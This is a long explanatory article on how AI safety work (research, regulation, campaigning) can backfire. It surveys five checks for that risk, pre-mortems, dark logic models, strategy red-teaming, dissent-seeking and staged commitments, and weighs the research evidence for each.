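# Methods for anticipating backfire in AI safety strategy

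## How AI safety work can backfire, and five ways to check for it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control over very capable systems. It includes technical research, such as work on alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developer intends), as well as regulation, lobbying, grant-making and public protest. Some of this work may raise the risk it is meant to lower. Planners have five main ways to check for this before they act: pre-mortems, red-teaming of strategies, seeking out people who disagree, explicit estimates of the chance of harm, and staged commitments with exit conditions.

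### Backfire, failure and waste

An action backfires when it leaves its own goal worse served than if nobody had taken it. Let S₁ be how safe the world is with the action and S₀ how safe it would be without it. The action's effect is S₁ − S₀. If the effect is negative, the action has backfired. If it is zero, the action has failed and its funding was wasted, but the world is no less safe. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the effect is positive or negative, and the clearest way to express it is as a probability of harm.

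A single programme can fail in one respect and backfire in another. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, a study of harms from health education, cites a British trial of a school improvement scheme called Achievement for All. The scheme failed to improve attendance and backfired on reading, where pupils made less progress. AI safety measures can also backfire. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results of adding a protective prompt to several language models. On one test, the hallucination rate of a Mistral model rose from 0.40 to 0.88 with the prompt.

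The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar distinction about politics in 1991, in a passage that *Reactionary rhetoric* reprints. Under the "perversity thesis" a reform worsens the problem it is meant to fix, under the "futility thesis" it has no effect, and under the "jeopardy thesis" it endangers some earlier achievement. Hirschman was cataloguing stock arguments against reform, and The New York Review of Books points out that opponents of gun control use both perversity and futility, though a law cannot both increase violence and leave it unchanged. Anyone can claim that a plan will backfire, so the claim alone proves little.

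Jeopardy also shows why planners must state their goal before they ask whether an intervention helps or harms. Suppose a regulation makes an AI takeover less likely but authoritarian government more likely. The regulation worked, with a harmful side effect, if the goal was only to prevent a takeover, but it may have backfired if the goal was a good outcome from AI as a whole.

### The main routes to backfire

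In June, Schmied (2026) posted *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The post opens with a quotation from *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Karnofsky cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. Schmied named *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), which covers only alignment work, as the nearest predecessor. Five routes to backfire recur across these sources.

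Safety work can speed up AI capabilities because its methods, its trained people and the excitement it creates also help those who want more powerful systems. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Tamay Besiroglu, who cofounded the AI governance institute Epoch AI in 2022, left to lead Mechanize, a startup that aims at the "full automation of all work". One founder's change of job is little evidence of how large the effect is. Schmied's list includes a larger example, the contribution of AI safety activity to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

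Safety work can also give false reassurance, so that developers or governments skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks closely track capability and training compute. A company could therefore present a model that is merely more capable as a safer one. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) proposes that safety measures shift risk from openly harmful outputs, which benchmarks catch, to the behaviour of groups of AI agents, which few people measure. It compares this to ice hockey, where a study linked compulsory helmets to more aggressive play.

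Guest and colleagues describe a related trap, the "dangerous valley", which can occur even when nobody is deceived. In an invented example, a system would earn its developer 20, and an accident would cost society 100, of which the developer would bear 30. At an accident risk of 80 percent, the developer expects to lose 24, more than it would earn, so it does not deploy the system. Alignment work then cuts the risk to 50 percent. The developer's expected loss falls to 15, so it deploys, and society takes on an expected loss of 50 for a gain of 20.

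Critics of campaigning worry most about political polarisation. Campaigning can turn people against a cause by tying it to a faction or to frightening behaviour. In September 2025, Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would taint respectable organisations by association. In April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the suspect had posted on the chat server of Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. The group condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, and The Decoder (2026) reported that a moderator had warned the suspect that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The head of Pause AI's American sister organisation still had to answer questions about the attack in the week of a peaceful demonstration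 on Capitol Hill.

So the association did form, but evidence of a loss of support is harder to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that same month that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all on the same side of the issue, though its source was the head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

Rules that keep AI in a few hands make it easier to regulate, but they also create a dangerous concentration of power. Guest and colleagues, for example, recommend licensing and limits on how many actors can deploy risky systems on their own authority, as a remedy for the dangerous valley. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner granted that a small number of companies can coordinate better, but objected that very powerful small groups have historically been bad for everyone else.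 Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. Concentration may be justified if the chance is one in two, but at one in a thousand it creates more risk than it removes.

Finally, a project can displace a better approach. Karnofsky's example was an alignment technique that excites people and fails after they adopt it in place of one that would have worked. A possible policy case is a federal bill of mid-2026 that, by Leicht's account, would have strengthened and funded the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. Leicht thought the safety gains were real but granted that better deals might come later, and whether the rejection helped or hurt depends on whether one does.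 *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* describes a subtler form of displacement, in which a poor framing of a problem catches on and draws attention to the wrong things.

Other entries on Schmied's list depend on contested views about the future. A takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile, and AI systems might deserve moral concern. Schmied guessed there was a 60 percent chance that AI safety work so far has done more good than harm, and added that this view could easily change.

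### Worse than 51 to 49

Karnofsky was gloomier about individual projects. Wiblin asked him whether a person could be 60 percent confident that a well-defined safety project does good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky answered, and put the figure at "50+ε%", meaning barely above 50 percent. But he was judging effects over billions of years. When Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for the next few decades, Karnofsky probably agreed that a narrower goal makes such odds more reasonable.

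Wiblin's 60 to 40 figure first compared a 60 percent chance of benefit with a 40 percent chance of a "neutral or harmful" result, which doesn't distinguish having no effect from backfiring. Later in the conversation, Wiblin said that most of this work will probably make no difference, and that the favourable odds apply to the part that does. If nine projects in ten make no difference, a project has a 6 percent chance of helping and a 4 percent chance of doing harm.

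Karnofsky did not conclude that people should stop working on AI safety. On this view, doubling all AI safety work at once would have better odds than 51 to 49, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose many independent projects of equal size each have a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm. With about a hundred projects, the chance that the total effect is positive is roughly 58 percent. With ten thousand, it is about 98 percent. This holds only if the projects are independent; if they all rest on one mistaken belief, ten thousand are no safer than one. All these odds are personal judgements, and *Quotes* questions whether anyone can weigh the effects precisely enough to tell if the net effect is good or bad.

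### Why ordinary planning misses these routes

Planners usually ask whether a plan will work, which can leave out the possibility that it will do harm. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a public health trial, notes that few projects in that field look explicitly for unintended harm. Health planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme should produce its benefits, but they less often draw a "dark logic model", which traces the steps to harm. The CICA team drew one in advance by going through five categories of harm and considering how agencies might interact in unintended ways, what had happened in similar programmes, and what people with local knowledge expected.

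Critics may also stay silent because they depend on the plan's author for a salary or a grant, and some of the best-informed critics work elsewhere. Karnofsky remarked that whatever one is trying to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. In global health, by contrast, nearly everybody wants fewer children to die of preventable disease. An AI safety group that consults only its own staff and allies is unlikely to hear from its opponents.

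Feedback on whether AI safety work has backfired is slow and sometimes never comes. Leicht observed that road safety campaigners can count deaths and change course, while no one can see a change in the risk of extinction. Karnofsky argued that technical work now has much better feedback than it once did, since researchers can tell whether they have solved the problem in front of them. But that feedback only shows whether the technique works. A team can learn that its test for deceptive models is accurate without learning whether the test led a company to deploy too early.

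Even when the outcome of an action is clear, people can disagree about whether it backfired. In a New York congressional primary in June 2026, the AI super PAC Leading the Future made the pro-safety candidate Alex Bores its top target. Bores lost to a candidate who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, who said the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning.

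Each of the five methods addresses one of these gaps:

- In a pre-mortem, planners assume that the plan has already gone wrong and write down why, so that they stop asking only whether it will work.
- Strategy red-teaming counters silence by assigning people to attack a plan and its assumptions (red-teaming an AI model for unsafe outputs is a different exercise).
- Seeking out people who disagree also counters silence, by bringing in authentic dissent, meaning objections from someone who really holds the opposing view.
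- With an explicit estimate of the chance of harm, planners have to consider backfire separately from failure and put a number on it.
- Staged commitments counter slow feedback: planners divide the work into steps, decide after each whether to go on, and fix exit conditions in advance, which are observable results that oblige them to stop or reverse course.

Guest and colleagues were already recommending formal red-teaming and outside experts for alignment projects in 2023.

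### The evidence ladder

Studies of whether these methods work can measure five different outcomes, which the table ranks from weakest to strongest evidence. The example for the weakest outcome is real. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* presents a dark logic model for hospital care in patients' homes, which produced a set of hypothetical harms and open research questions. The other examples in the table are invented and concern groups that plan protests in favour of an AI safety law.

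| Rung | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More objections listed | *Hospital at home* sets out hypothetical harms of virtual wards |
| 2 | Lower confidence | Organisers cut their estimate that a protest will help from 80 to 60 percent |
| 3 | A changed plan | They hold a public meeting in place of a blockade |
| 4 | Better results | Support for the law rises more, on average, where groups used the method |
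| 5 | Fewer harmful actions | Groups that used the method stage fewer protests that reduce support |

The top two rungs can come apart. Average results may improve because good protests got better, while just as many protests do harm.

A longer list of risks prevents a harmful action only if four things happen: the list includes the way the plan would actually cause harm, the planners take that risk seriously, they change the plan because of it, and the change removes the harm without adding another. If each step succeeds half the time, given that the earlier ones did, the exercise prevents one harmful action in sixteen, even if every team that tries it writes a longer list.

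People can also know the risks well and carry on. Karnofsky described many ways safety work might do harm and remained excited to do it. That may be the right decision, but a study that only counted the risks people listed would score it as a success for the method whether or not the decision was right. Dropping good plans is as serious a mistake as carrying out bad ones. A group that cancels every plan takes no harmful actions but also no helpful ones, so a study at the top of the ladder has to count the good plans that people dropped along with the bad ones.

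## Pre-mortems

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem, in which planners assume that their plan has already failed and ask why it failed. The name reverses "post-mortem", an examination that comes too late to help the patient (Klein 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). Klein wrote for managers whose projects might run late or flop. A plan can backfire without doing either, so planners need to reword Klein's question if they want to use it to look for backfire.

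### Klein's procedure

The leader briefs the team on the plan, then tells them that it has failed spectacularly. In the version from Klein's 2003 book, which the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* condenses into a handout, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a complete and embarrassing disaster. The crystal ball doesn't show why the plan failed, so the team has to supply the cause.

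Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about. In one session, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Next, the project manager reads one reason aloud, and each person in turn adds a different one until the lists run out. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide from EFCOG, a group of contractors who run American nuclear sites, recommends reading one reason at a time because the first speaker's whole list might cover everything the next person had written.

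Finally, the team revises the plan. The handout recommends dealing with the two or three worst problems straight away, holding another meeting about the rest, and reviewing the list every three or four months for early signs of trouble.

Other users have changed the details. The nuclear contractors suggest inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project, and they have the whole team work out a response to each risk. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposed a second session halfway through a project, because earlier research had found project teams unusually open to change at that point. The support for this "midmortem" was feedback from 14 business students.

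### Certainty and permission to speak

One explanation for why pre-mortems might work is that participants treat the failure as certain. Klein argues that people who ask what could go wrong still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, which limits what they look for. If they take the failure as a fact, they only have to explain it. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues note in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* that this also saves participants from arguing about how likely failure is.

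The other explanation is social. Someone who criticises a plan at a launch meeting may seem disloyal, but in a pre-mortem everyone is asked to find flaws. McDermott (2023) attended a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. Klein's best example concerns software for military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

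If premortems work because people treat failure as certain, a person working alone should benefit about as much as a team. If permission to criticise matters more, the benefit should appear mainly in groups where speaking up is risky. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared 43 students who did the exercise either alone or in groups, and found no significant difference in how far their confidence fell. But the plan was a university's instruction to change email passwords within five days, which nobody in the room had written. The students had little to fear from criticising it, so the experiment was unlikely to detect the benefit of permission.

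### Longer lists and lower confidence

The pre-mortem is popular but has rarely been tested. Dickinson found 278,000 search results for it in March 2018 but only a handful of experiments.

Klein's article cites one study, from 1989, in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had people explain a possible future event. Those who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than those who considered that it might happen. Klein's article says the researchers found a 30 percent increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but they did not assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. Ten years after Klein's article, the nuclear contractors' guide cited the same figure as an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. The 1989 study is on rung 1 of the evidence ladder,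 which runs from more objections listed (rung 1) to fewer harmful actions (rung 5).

Two larger datasets are also on that rung. In a 2009 experiment that Dickinson summarises, 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for signs of fraud, and those who used a pre-mortem identified more and better risks than those who brainstormed. The nuclear contractors reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which identified 1,232 risks, about 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 74 percent came from pre-mortems and 26 percent from later reviews. But the pre-mortem always came first, so its share includes the obvious risks that any method would have found. The contractors also did not report how many of the risks came true or what unlisted problems occurred.

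Rung 2, that pre-mortems lower confidence, has better support. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak and split them among five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, an open critique, and a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem cut confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group.

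That recovery is reasonable if the solutions are good, but if they are poor, the team has a flawed plan and is more confident in it for having checked it. The students never carried out the plan, so the experiment did not test whether their solutions were good.

In another experiment, Keysor and colleagues asked 53 students to imagine that the password plan had failed, imagine that it had succeeded, or do an unrelated task. Imagining failure lowered confidence more than either alternative (p = 0.024). Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident, and neither study could show that they were, because neither plan had an outcome to compare with the ratings.

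### Changed plans and better results

*How to Catch a Black Swan*, by Gallop, and a 2016 article on the same research describe the most informative laboratory test of pre-mortems, which used a real engineering failure. Of 101 experienced managers and engineers, 51 used a pre-mortem and 50 brainstormed. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to review a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the proposed changes for creativity and usefulness. The pre-mortem teams found more high-quality risks and proposed better changes. They were also more likely to find the "black swans", unlikely but potentially catastrophic risks that the planners in the historical case had missed.

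This is better evidence than a count of reasons, because the researchers could check the lists against history. It also reaches rung 3, a changed plan, though only on paper. But the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so the sample is only about twenty teams, or ten for each method. The participants also had no stake in the torpedo, so they could recommend changes without giving up anything of their own.

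Evidence from teams with a stake in their plans is mixed. Dickinson cites a 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in six classes, which found that teams that held a pre-mortem became better at seeing one another's perspectives and took steps to improve their results. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams with 68 members in total held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Few teams scaled their games back, which shows that a team can identify a problem and write down a solution but leave its plan mostly unchanged. The study had no comparison group, so some teams may have cut more than they would have without a pre-mortem.

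One field trial, completed at Michigan Technological University in 2017, reached rung 4 (better results). In it, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. *Premortem light*, which seems to describe the same trial, reports that the plans were also better.

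Two follow-up experiments compared the pre-mortem with a similar method in which people describe the worst case. In one, with 72 participants, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions people gave, though the kinds differed. In the other, 82 participants considered a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. So a pre-mortem may be better than no special method, but not always better than other ways of thinking about disaster. None of these experiments measured whether people took fewer harmful actions (rung 5). A foul in a field exercise is a mistake in carrying out a plan, whereas a plan can backfire even when it is carried out exactly as intended.

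### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports the largest set of studies, which is also the least encouraging. It covers three preregistered studies (the researchers fixed their methods and predictions before collecting data) and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Everyone except the health group could earn money for doing well.

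Some participants then did a pre-mortem, imagining that they had done badly and listing at least two reasons. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined doing well. The remaining comparison groups either imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. Everyone could try to improve their results, for example by doing some research or changing a prediction.

The pre-mortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. They also did no more than anyone else to improve their results, so the exercise reached only rung 2.

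This result may not apply directly to a team planning a project. Luck does decide many basketball games, so some of the blame placed on it was accurate. The participants also worked alone, with no colleagues to hear from and no manager to revise the plan, so the studies tested the effect of treating failure as certain, but not of giving people permission to speak. However, these studies are far larger than any in which a pre-mortem changed a plan, and Roose and colleagues saw a similar gap between knowing and acting in real teams.

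AI safety planners have particular reason to look beyond explanations that only blame outsiders, because most of the ways their plans could backfire depend on someone else's actions, such as a company misreading a test result or a legislature overreacting to a campaign. "The company misused our work" may be accurate and still lead to no change unless the planners also ask what made the misuse easy. Bettin and colleagues did something similar in a pre-mortem on a tablet that libraries would lend to people who had never used a computer. Several of the failures they imagined, such as a phone network or video service going down, were outside their control, so they planned for the device to detect the outage and tell users that the problem was temporary and not their fault.

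Timing is a further obstacle. Tim Koller and Dan Lovallo, who write on business decisions, say that a pre-mortem follows the decision to go ahead and is not meant to change it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that holding one on a plan generally "won't cause it to be abandoned" but will lead to useful adjustments. Adjustments are enough for a sound plan with weak details, but a plan that is likely to do more harm than good may need to be dropped. A pre-mortem for backfire therefore has to come before the decision, with cancellation as a real option.

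Pre-mortems can threaten a plan's supporters. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, used the method on American defence strategies and warned that internal opponents could use the results against a plan, that somebody could leak them, and that participants might weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI safety group might want to do the same, but without a record nobody can later check whether the group foresaw the harm that occurred.

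### Asking how success could do harm

Asking "The plan failed; why?" mostly produces reasons a plan might achieve nothing. To find backfire, planners need to ask, "The plan met its target, and the world is less safe than if we had done nothing; why?" Without the comparison with doing nothing, people will list dangers that would have existed anyway, such as a reckless company releasing a powerful model.

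No experiment described above tested this wording, but *Farsight* (2024) suggests that people can look for harm both in malfunctions and in features that work as expected. It tested, with AI developers, a tool that prompts people to consider harms while they prototype AI applications. After using it, people could list more harms without its help, though the harms were no more severe or likely on average. Some participants started from malfunctions, such as a wrong summary, which is where Klein's question directs attention. Others considered harms from the feature working as expected, such as students using it to cheat on homework.

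One member of the AI alignment community has proposed a pre-mortem for the whole field, on the premise that some of its work increases existential risk. The proposal excludes mediocre projects that merely waste money. In one example, nobody would deploy a house-cleaning robot until researchers had solved enough of the alignment problem for it to clean properly. Once they do, the robot goes on the market and the profits fund more capable AI. The proposal also calls for confidential interviews to find out whether each organisation has a process for managing accidental harm, whether an outsider has vetted the process, and whether it has ever led the organisation to curtail a project. A project curtailed this way would be evidence of a changed plan, which most pre-mortem studies lack.

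Suppose a nonprofit plans to publish a benchmark that measures how well AI models can break into computer networks. It wants developers to detect this ability before they release a model, and it aims for every leading developer to use the benchmark within a year. If the team asks Klein's question, it will think of reasons developers might not adopt the benchmark and try to remove them. The table lists four such reasons and their obvious remedies. The last column answers the reworded question, which supposes that every leading developer has adopted the benchmark and the world is less safe as a result.

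| Why the benchmark failed | Remedy | Why its success made the world less safe |
|---|---|---|
| It was too expensive to run | Release it free, with automatic scoring | Developers used the automatic score to train models that were better at breaking in |
| Managers could not interpret the results | Give one score and a pass mark | Developers treated a pass as proof of safety and skipped wider testing |
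| Experts doubted that the tasks were realistic | Publish every task with a worked solution | Criminals learned from the solutions and used the rankings to choose a model |
| Developers preferred a rival test | Persuade regulators to require this one by name | The law kept an outdated test in use after better ones appeared |

The remedies make the benchmark more likely to meet its target, but each also creates a way for it to cause harm. A team could therefore hold an ordinary pre-mortem, fix every problem it found, regain its confidence as the students with the flu plan did, and publish a more dangerous benchmark than the one it started with.

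Once it has both sets of answers, the team might keep the tasks private and have an outside tester run them. It might also drop the pass mark, state in every report that a low score does not show that a model is safe, and set a date for retiring the test. However, other researchers cannot check private tasks for errors, and fewer developers may take part.

A pre-mortem cannot show whether a plan's benefits outweigh its harms, because it assumes the harm instead of estimating how likely it is. An inventive group can explain how almost any plan led to disaster, including a plan that is very likely to help. One partial check is to ask the opposite question too: "We did not publish the benchmark, and the world is less safe than if we had; why?" The answer might be that a developer released a model without discovering that it could break into hospital networks. Answering both questions helps keep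 a group from treating inaction as the safe choice, though the group still has to judge which story is more likely.

### Dark logic models

A pre-mortem lists reasons a plan might fail, and a dark logic model links such reasons into a path to harm. *‘Dark logic’* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. Bonell had a personal reason to want it, having led the evaluation of the Young People's Development Programme, an English scheme for 13- to 15-year-olds whom teachers and social workers considered at risk. The programme offered mentoring, arts, sport and extra education, and aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school.

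The evaluators compared 1,637 young people at 27 programme sites with 1,087 at 27 similar sites without the programme. Girls in the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies, and more than twice as many participants played truant. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were not randomly assigned and many participants dropped out of the study, but the evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They had not considered beforehand how it might do harm, so they had not collected the data needed to test an explanation.

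Bonell and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary logic model and then examining its assumptions in the three ways that the CICA team later used. One is to consider how people will respond to the rules and incentives around them. The government set recruitment and retention targets for the youth programme and paid less attention to whether sites delivered it as designed. Some sites met their targets by taking pupils whose schools made them attend the programme instead of lessons. Those pupils may have felt that adults had labelled them troublemakers, and behaved accordingly. A team might have thought of this if it had asked how the programme could meet its recruitment targets and still raise pregnancy rates.

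Planners can also compare their programme with similar ones, ideally some that worked and some that did harm. CAS-Carrera, an American programme with good results, did not select teenagers for risky behaviour, whereas some programmes that did had made things worse by bringing those teenagers together. Finally, planners can consult people who know the local conditions. The managers of the English sites could have told the evaluators that staff were extremely anxious about recruitment and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to fund their existing work.

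The same steps would turn an entry in the benchmark table into a causal chain:

1. The nonprofit publishes the benchmark with automatic scoring.
2. Engineers at a developer use the score to compare versions of a model during training.
3. Managers reward the engineers for higher scores.
4. The model becomes better at breaking into networks than it would have been without the benchmark.
5. The developer releases it before its safeguards have caught up.

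The nonprofit can investigate each step by asking engineers whether they would use the score this way and by looking at what developers did with earlier benchmarks. It can also see where to intervene. Keeping the tasks private would block step 2, and an agreement with developers not to train on the benchmark might too. A chain also makes a far-fetched story easier to notice, since every step has to happen for the harm to occur.

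Bonell and colleagues distinguish a "paradoxical effect", in which a programme worsens the problem it targets, from a "harmful externality", in which it causes a different problem. A paradoxical effect is a backfire. They reviewed 43 study protocols that Britain's main funder of public health evaluations had supported since 2010. Of these, 14 did not mention harm, 17 covered only paradoxical effects, and 12 included plans to look for other harms. Only one included a plan to study how the harm came about.

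Some researchers have since adopted the method. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* advises trial teams to follow the three steps, and cites a review in which only 15 percent of protocols for such trials listed expected harms. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022) built a broader framework for the same purpose in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions*. *Focused deterrence intervention to reduce serious violence* is the protocol for a trial in which police officers visit people at risk of violent offending. Its dark logic model includes the possibility that the visits will increase offending, for example because a person who receives a visit concludes that somebody has informed on them and takes revenge.

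These papers show that researchers can use dark logic models to name specific harms before a programme begins. They do not compare programmes with and without a model, so they provide no evidence that the models reduce harm. The youth programme is not evidence of this either, because Bonell and colleagues drew up its dark logic after they knew the result. They expect even a careful model to miss some harms, and advise evaluators to keep looking for unpredicted effects.

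## Red-teaming a strategy with assigned critics

With pre-mortems and dark logic models, the people who wrote the plan search for the harm it could do. A strategy red team instead assigns critics to attack the plan, so nobody has to volunteer an unwelcome objection.

### How a red team works

The head of the organisation or its board should appoint the red team, because a plan's author might choose gentle critics or give them too little time. Besides the finished proposal, the team needs to see the evidence and calculations behind it, which contain many of the errors, and the options the planners rejected, which show what they were worried about.

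The critics first list every assumption the plan depends on and ask what would happen if each were false. Then they act out how the people affected by the plan might react. Suppose a coalition wants a law that fines AI developers for failing to report serious safety incidents. One critic plays a developer's lawyer, who advises the company to stop investigating ambiguous failures because it cannot be fined for failing to report incidents it never found. Another plays a senator who will support the law if the coalition gives up an existing rule on outside testing. A third plays a voter who hears of very few incidents and decides that AI must be safe. If the lawyer's advice is realistic, the law could leave everyone knowing less about incidents than before.

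Finally, the planners have to answer each serious objection, either by changing the plan or by explaining in writing why they will not. Whoever approves the plan reads both the objection and the reply. Without this requirement, an organisation can commission a red team and then ignore its objections.

### GiveWell's red team

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants to them, has published what a red team found and what changed as a result. It works in global health, where results are easier to count than in AI safety. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes how the red team examined four charities that had received more than a billion dollars on GiveWell's recommendation. From August to November 2023, about five researchers worked full-time for two weeks on each charity. Most had little experience of the programme they were examining, which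 made them less attached to earlier conclusions. Another five to seven colleagues who knew the subject answered their questions and assessed their arguments, and one to four outside experts commented on each charity.

The team identified four mistakes and ten issues that GiveWell had known about but put off addressing. One mistake was trusting a single source for death rates. Across the Nigerian states where one of the charities worked, that source's estimates of child deaths tended to be high where United Nations estimates were low. Another was assuming that only 5 percent of people would get a mosquito net without a GiveWell-funded campaign, a figure from trials about 30 years old.

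GiveWell then published a guess that fixing these problems would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount, out of about $325 million. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that the fixes added about $37 million in grants and removed about $20 million, out of about $340 million. Most of the change came from comparing several sources on disease. For example, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad after concluding that its usual source greatly understated malaria there.

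This is good evidence of a changed plan, which is rung 3 of the evidence ladder. It is harder to say whether the results were better (rung 4), because the amounts are GiveWell's own estimates of what it would have done without the red team, and nobody has compared the new grants with the ones they replaced. Some valid criticisms did not change GiveWell's grants. For example, GiveWell now thinks that 25 to 30 percent of young children would sleep under a net without its campaigns, which makes the campaigns 20 to 25 percent less cost-effective.

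At least one of the red team's criticisms would have made GiveWell's estimates less accurate if GiveWell had accepted it without checking. The red team suspected that GiveWell was overrating New Incentives, a charity that pays families in Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated, by about 10 percent, because vaccination seemed to be rising quickly without the payments. GiveWell analysed ten years of surveys and concluded that the unvaccinated share of the population had been falling more slowly than it had assumed, so it raised its estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness by 8 to 20 percent.

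The red team mainly asked whether GiveWell was overestimating or underestimating how much good its grants did. A few of its concerns were about harm, such as whether mass net campaigns weaken the clinics that routinely hand out nets, or whether GiveWell's money drives other funders away. These were among the areas where GiveWell made less progress. It scored its work on other funders at 5 out of 10. It had commissioned a $197,000 outside review but postponed most of the remaining work when cuts to American aid became more urgent.

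The follow-up uncovered one possible backfire. The red team had criticised GiveWell for studying each programme in isolation, and when staff looked at how programmes interact, they found evidence that a newer type of mosquito net might increase malaria in places that use certain indoor insecticide sprays. But the red team did not flag signs of substantial publication bias in the main body of research behind one of the four charities, which someone pointed out after the effort ended.

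### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Assigned critics can work in two ways. In devil's advocacy, they only criticize the plan. In dialectical inquiry, they also argue for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, and the decision-makers hear both sides debate before choosing one plan or combining the two. The management scholar Richard Mason published the founding study of dialectical inquiry in 1969.

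A devil's advocate against the incident-reporting law would argue that fines discourage companies from looking for incidents. In a dialectical inquiry, the critics would first identify the coalition's belief that companies know about their incidents and hide them. They would then assume the opposite, that companies often do not recognise their incidents and would share what they know if it were safe. The natural plan would then be a confidential reporting scheme without penalties.

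Devil's advocacy takes less preparation, but it can leave a group with a damaged plan and no replacement. Dialectical inquiry supplies an alternative, which also makes it easier for the group to abandon its first idea. However, a plan made by reversing the original's assumptions can be just as mistaken, and a debate between two plans hides the assumptions they share. Both reporting schemes, for instance, assume that someone competent will read the reports.

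### Five decades of experiments

In the usual experiment, groups work on a business problem using one of these methods or a gentler one. The gentler methods are the "expert" approach, in which groups get an unchallenged recommendation, and the "consensus" approach, in which they talk until they agree. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's.

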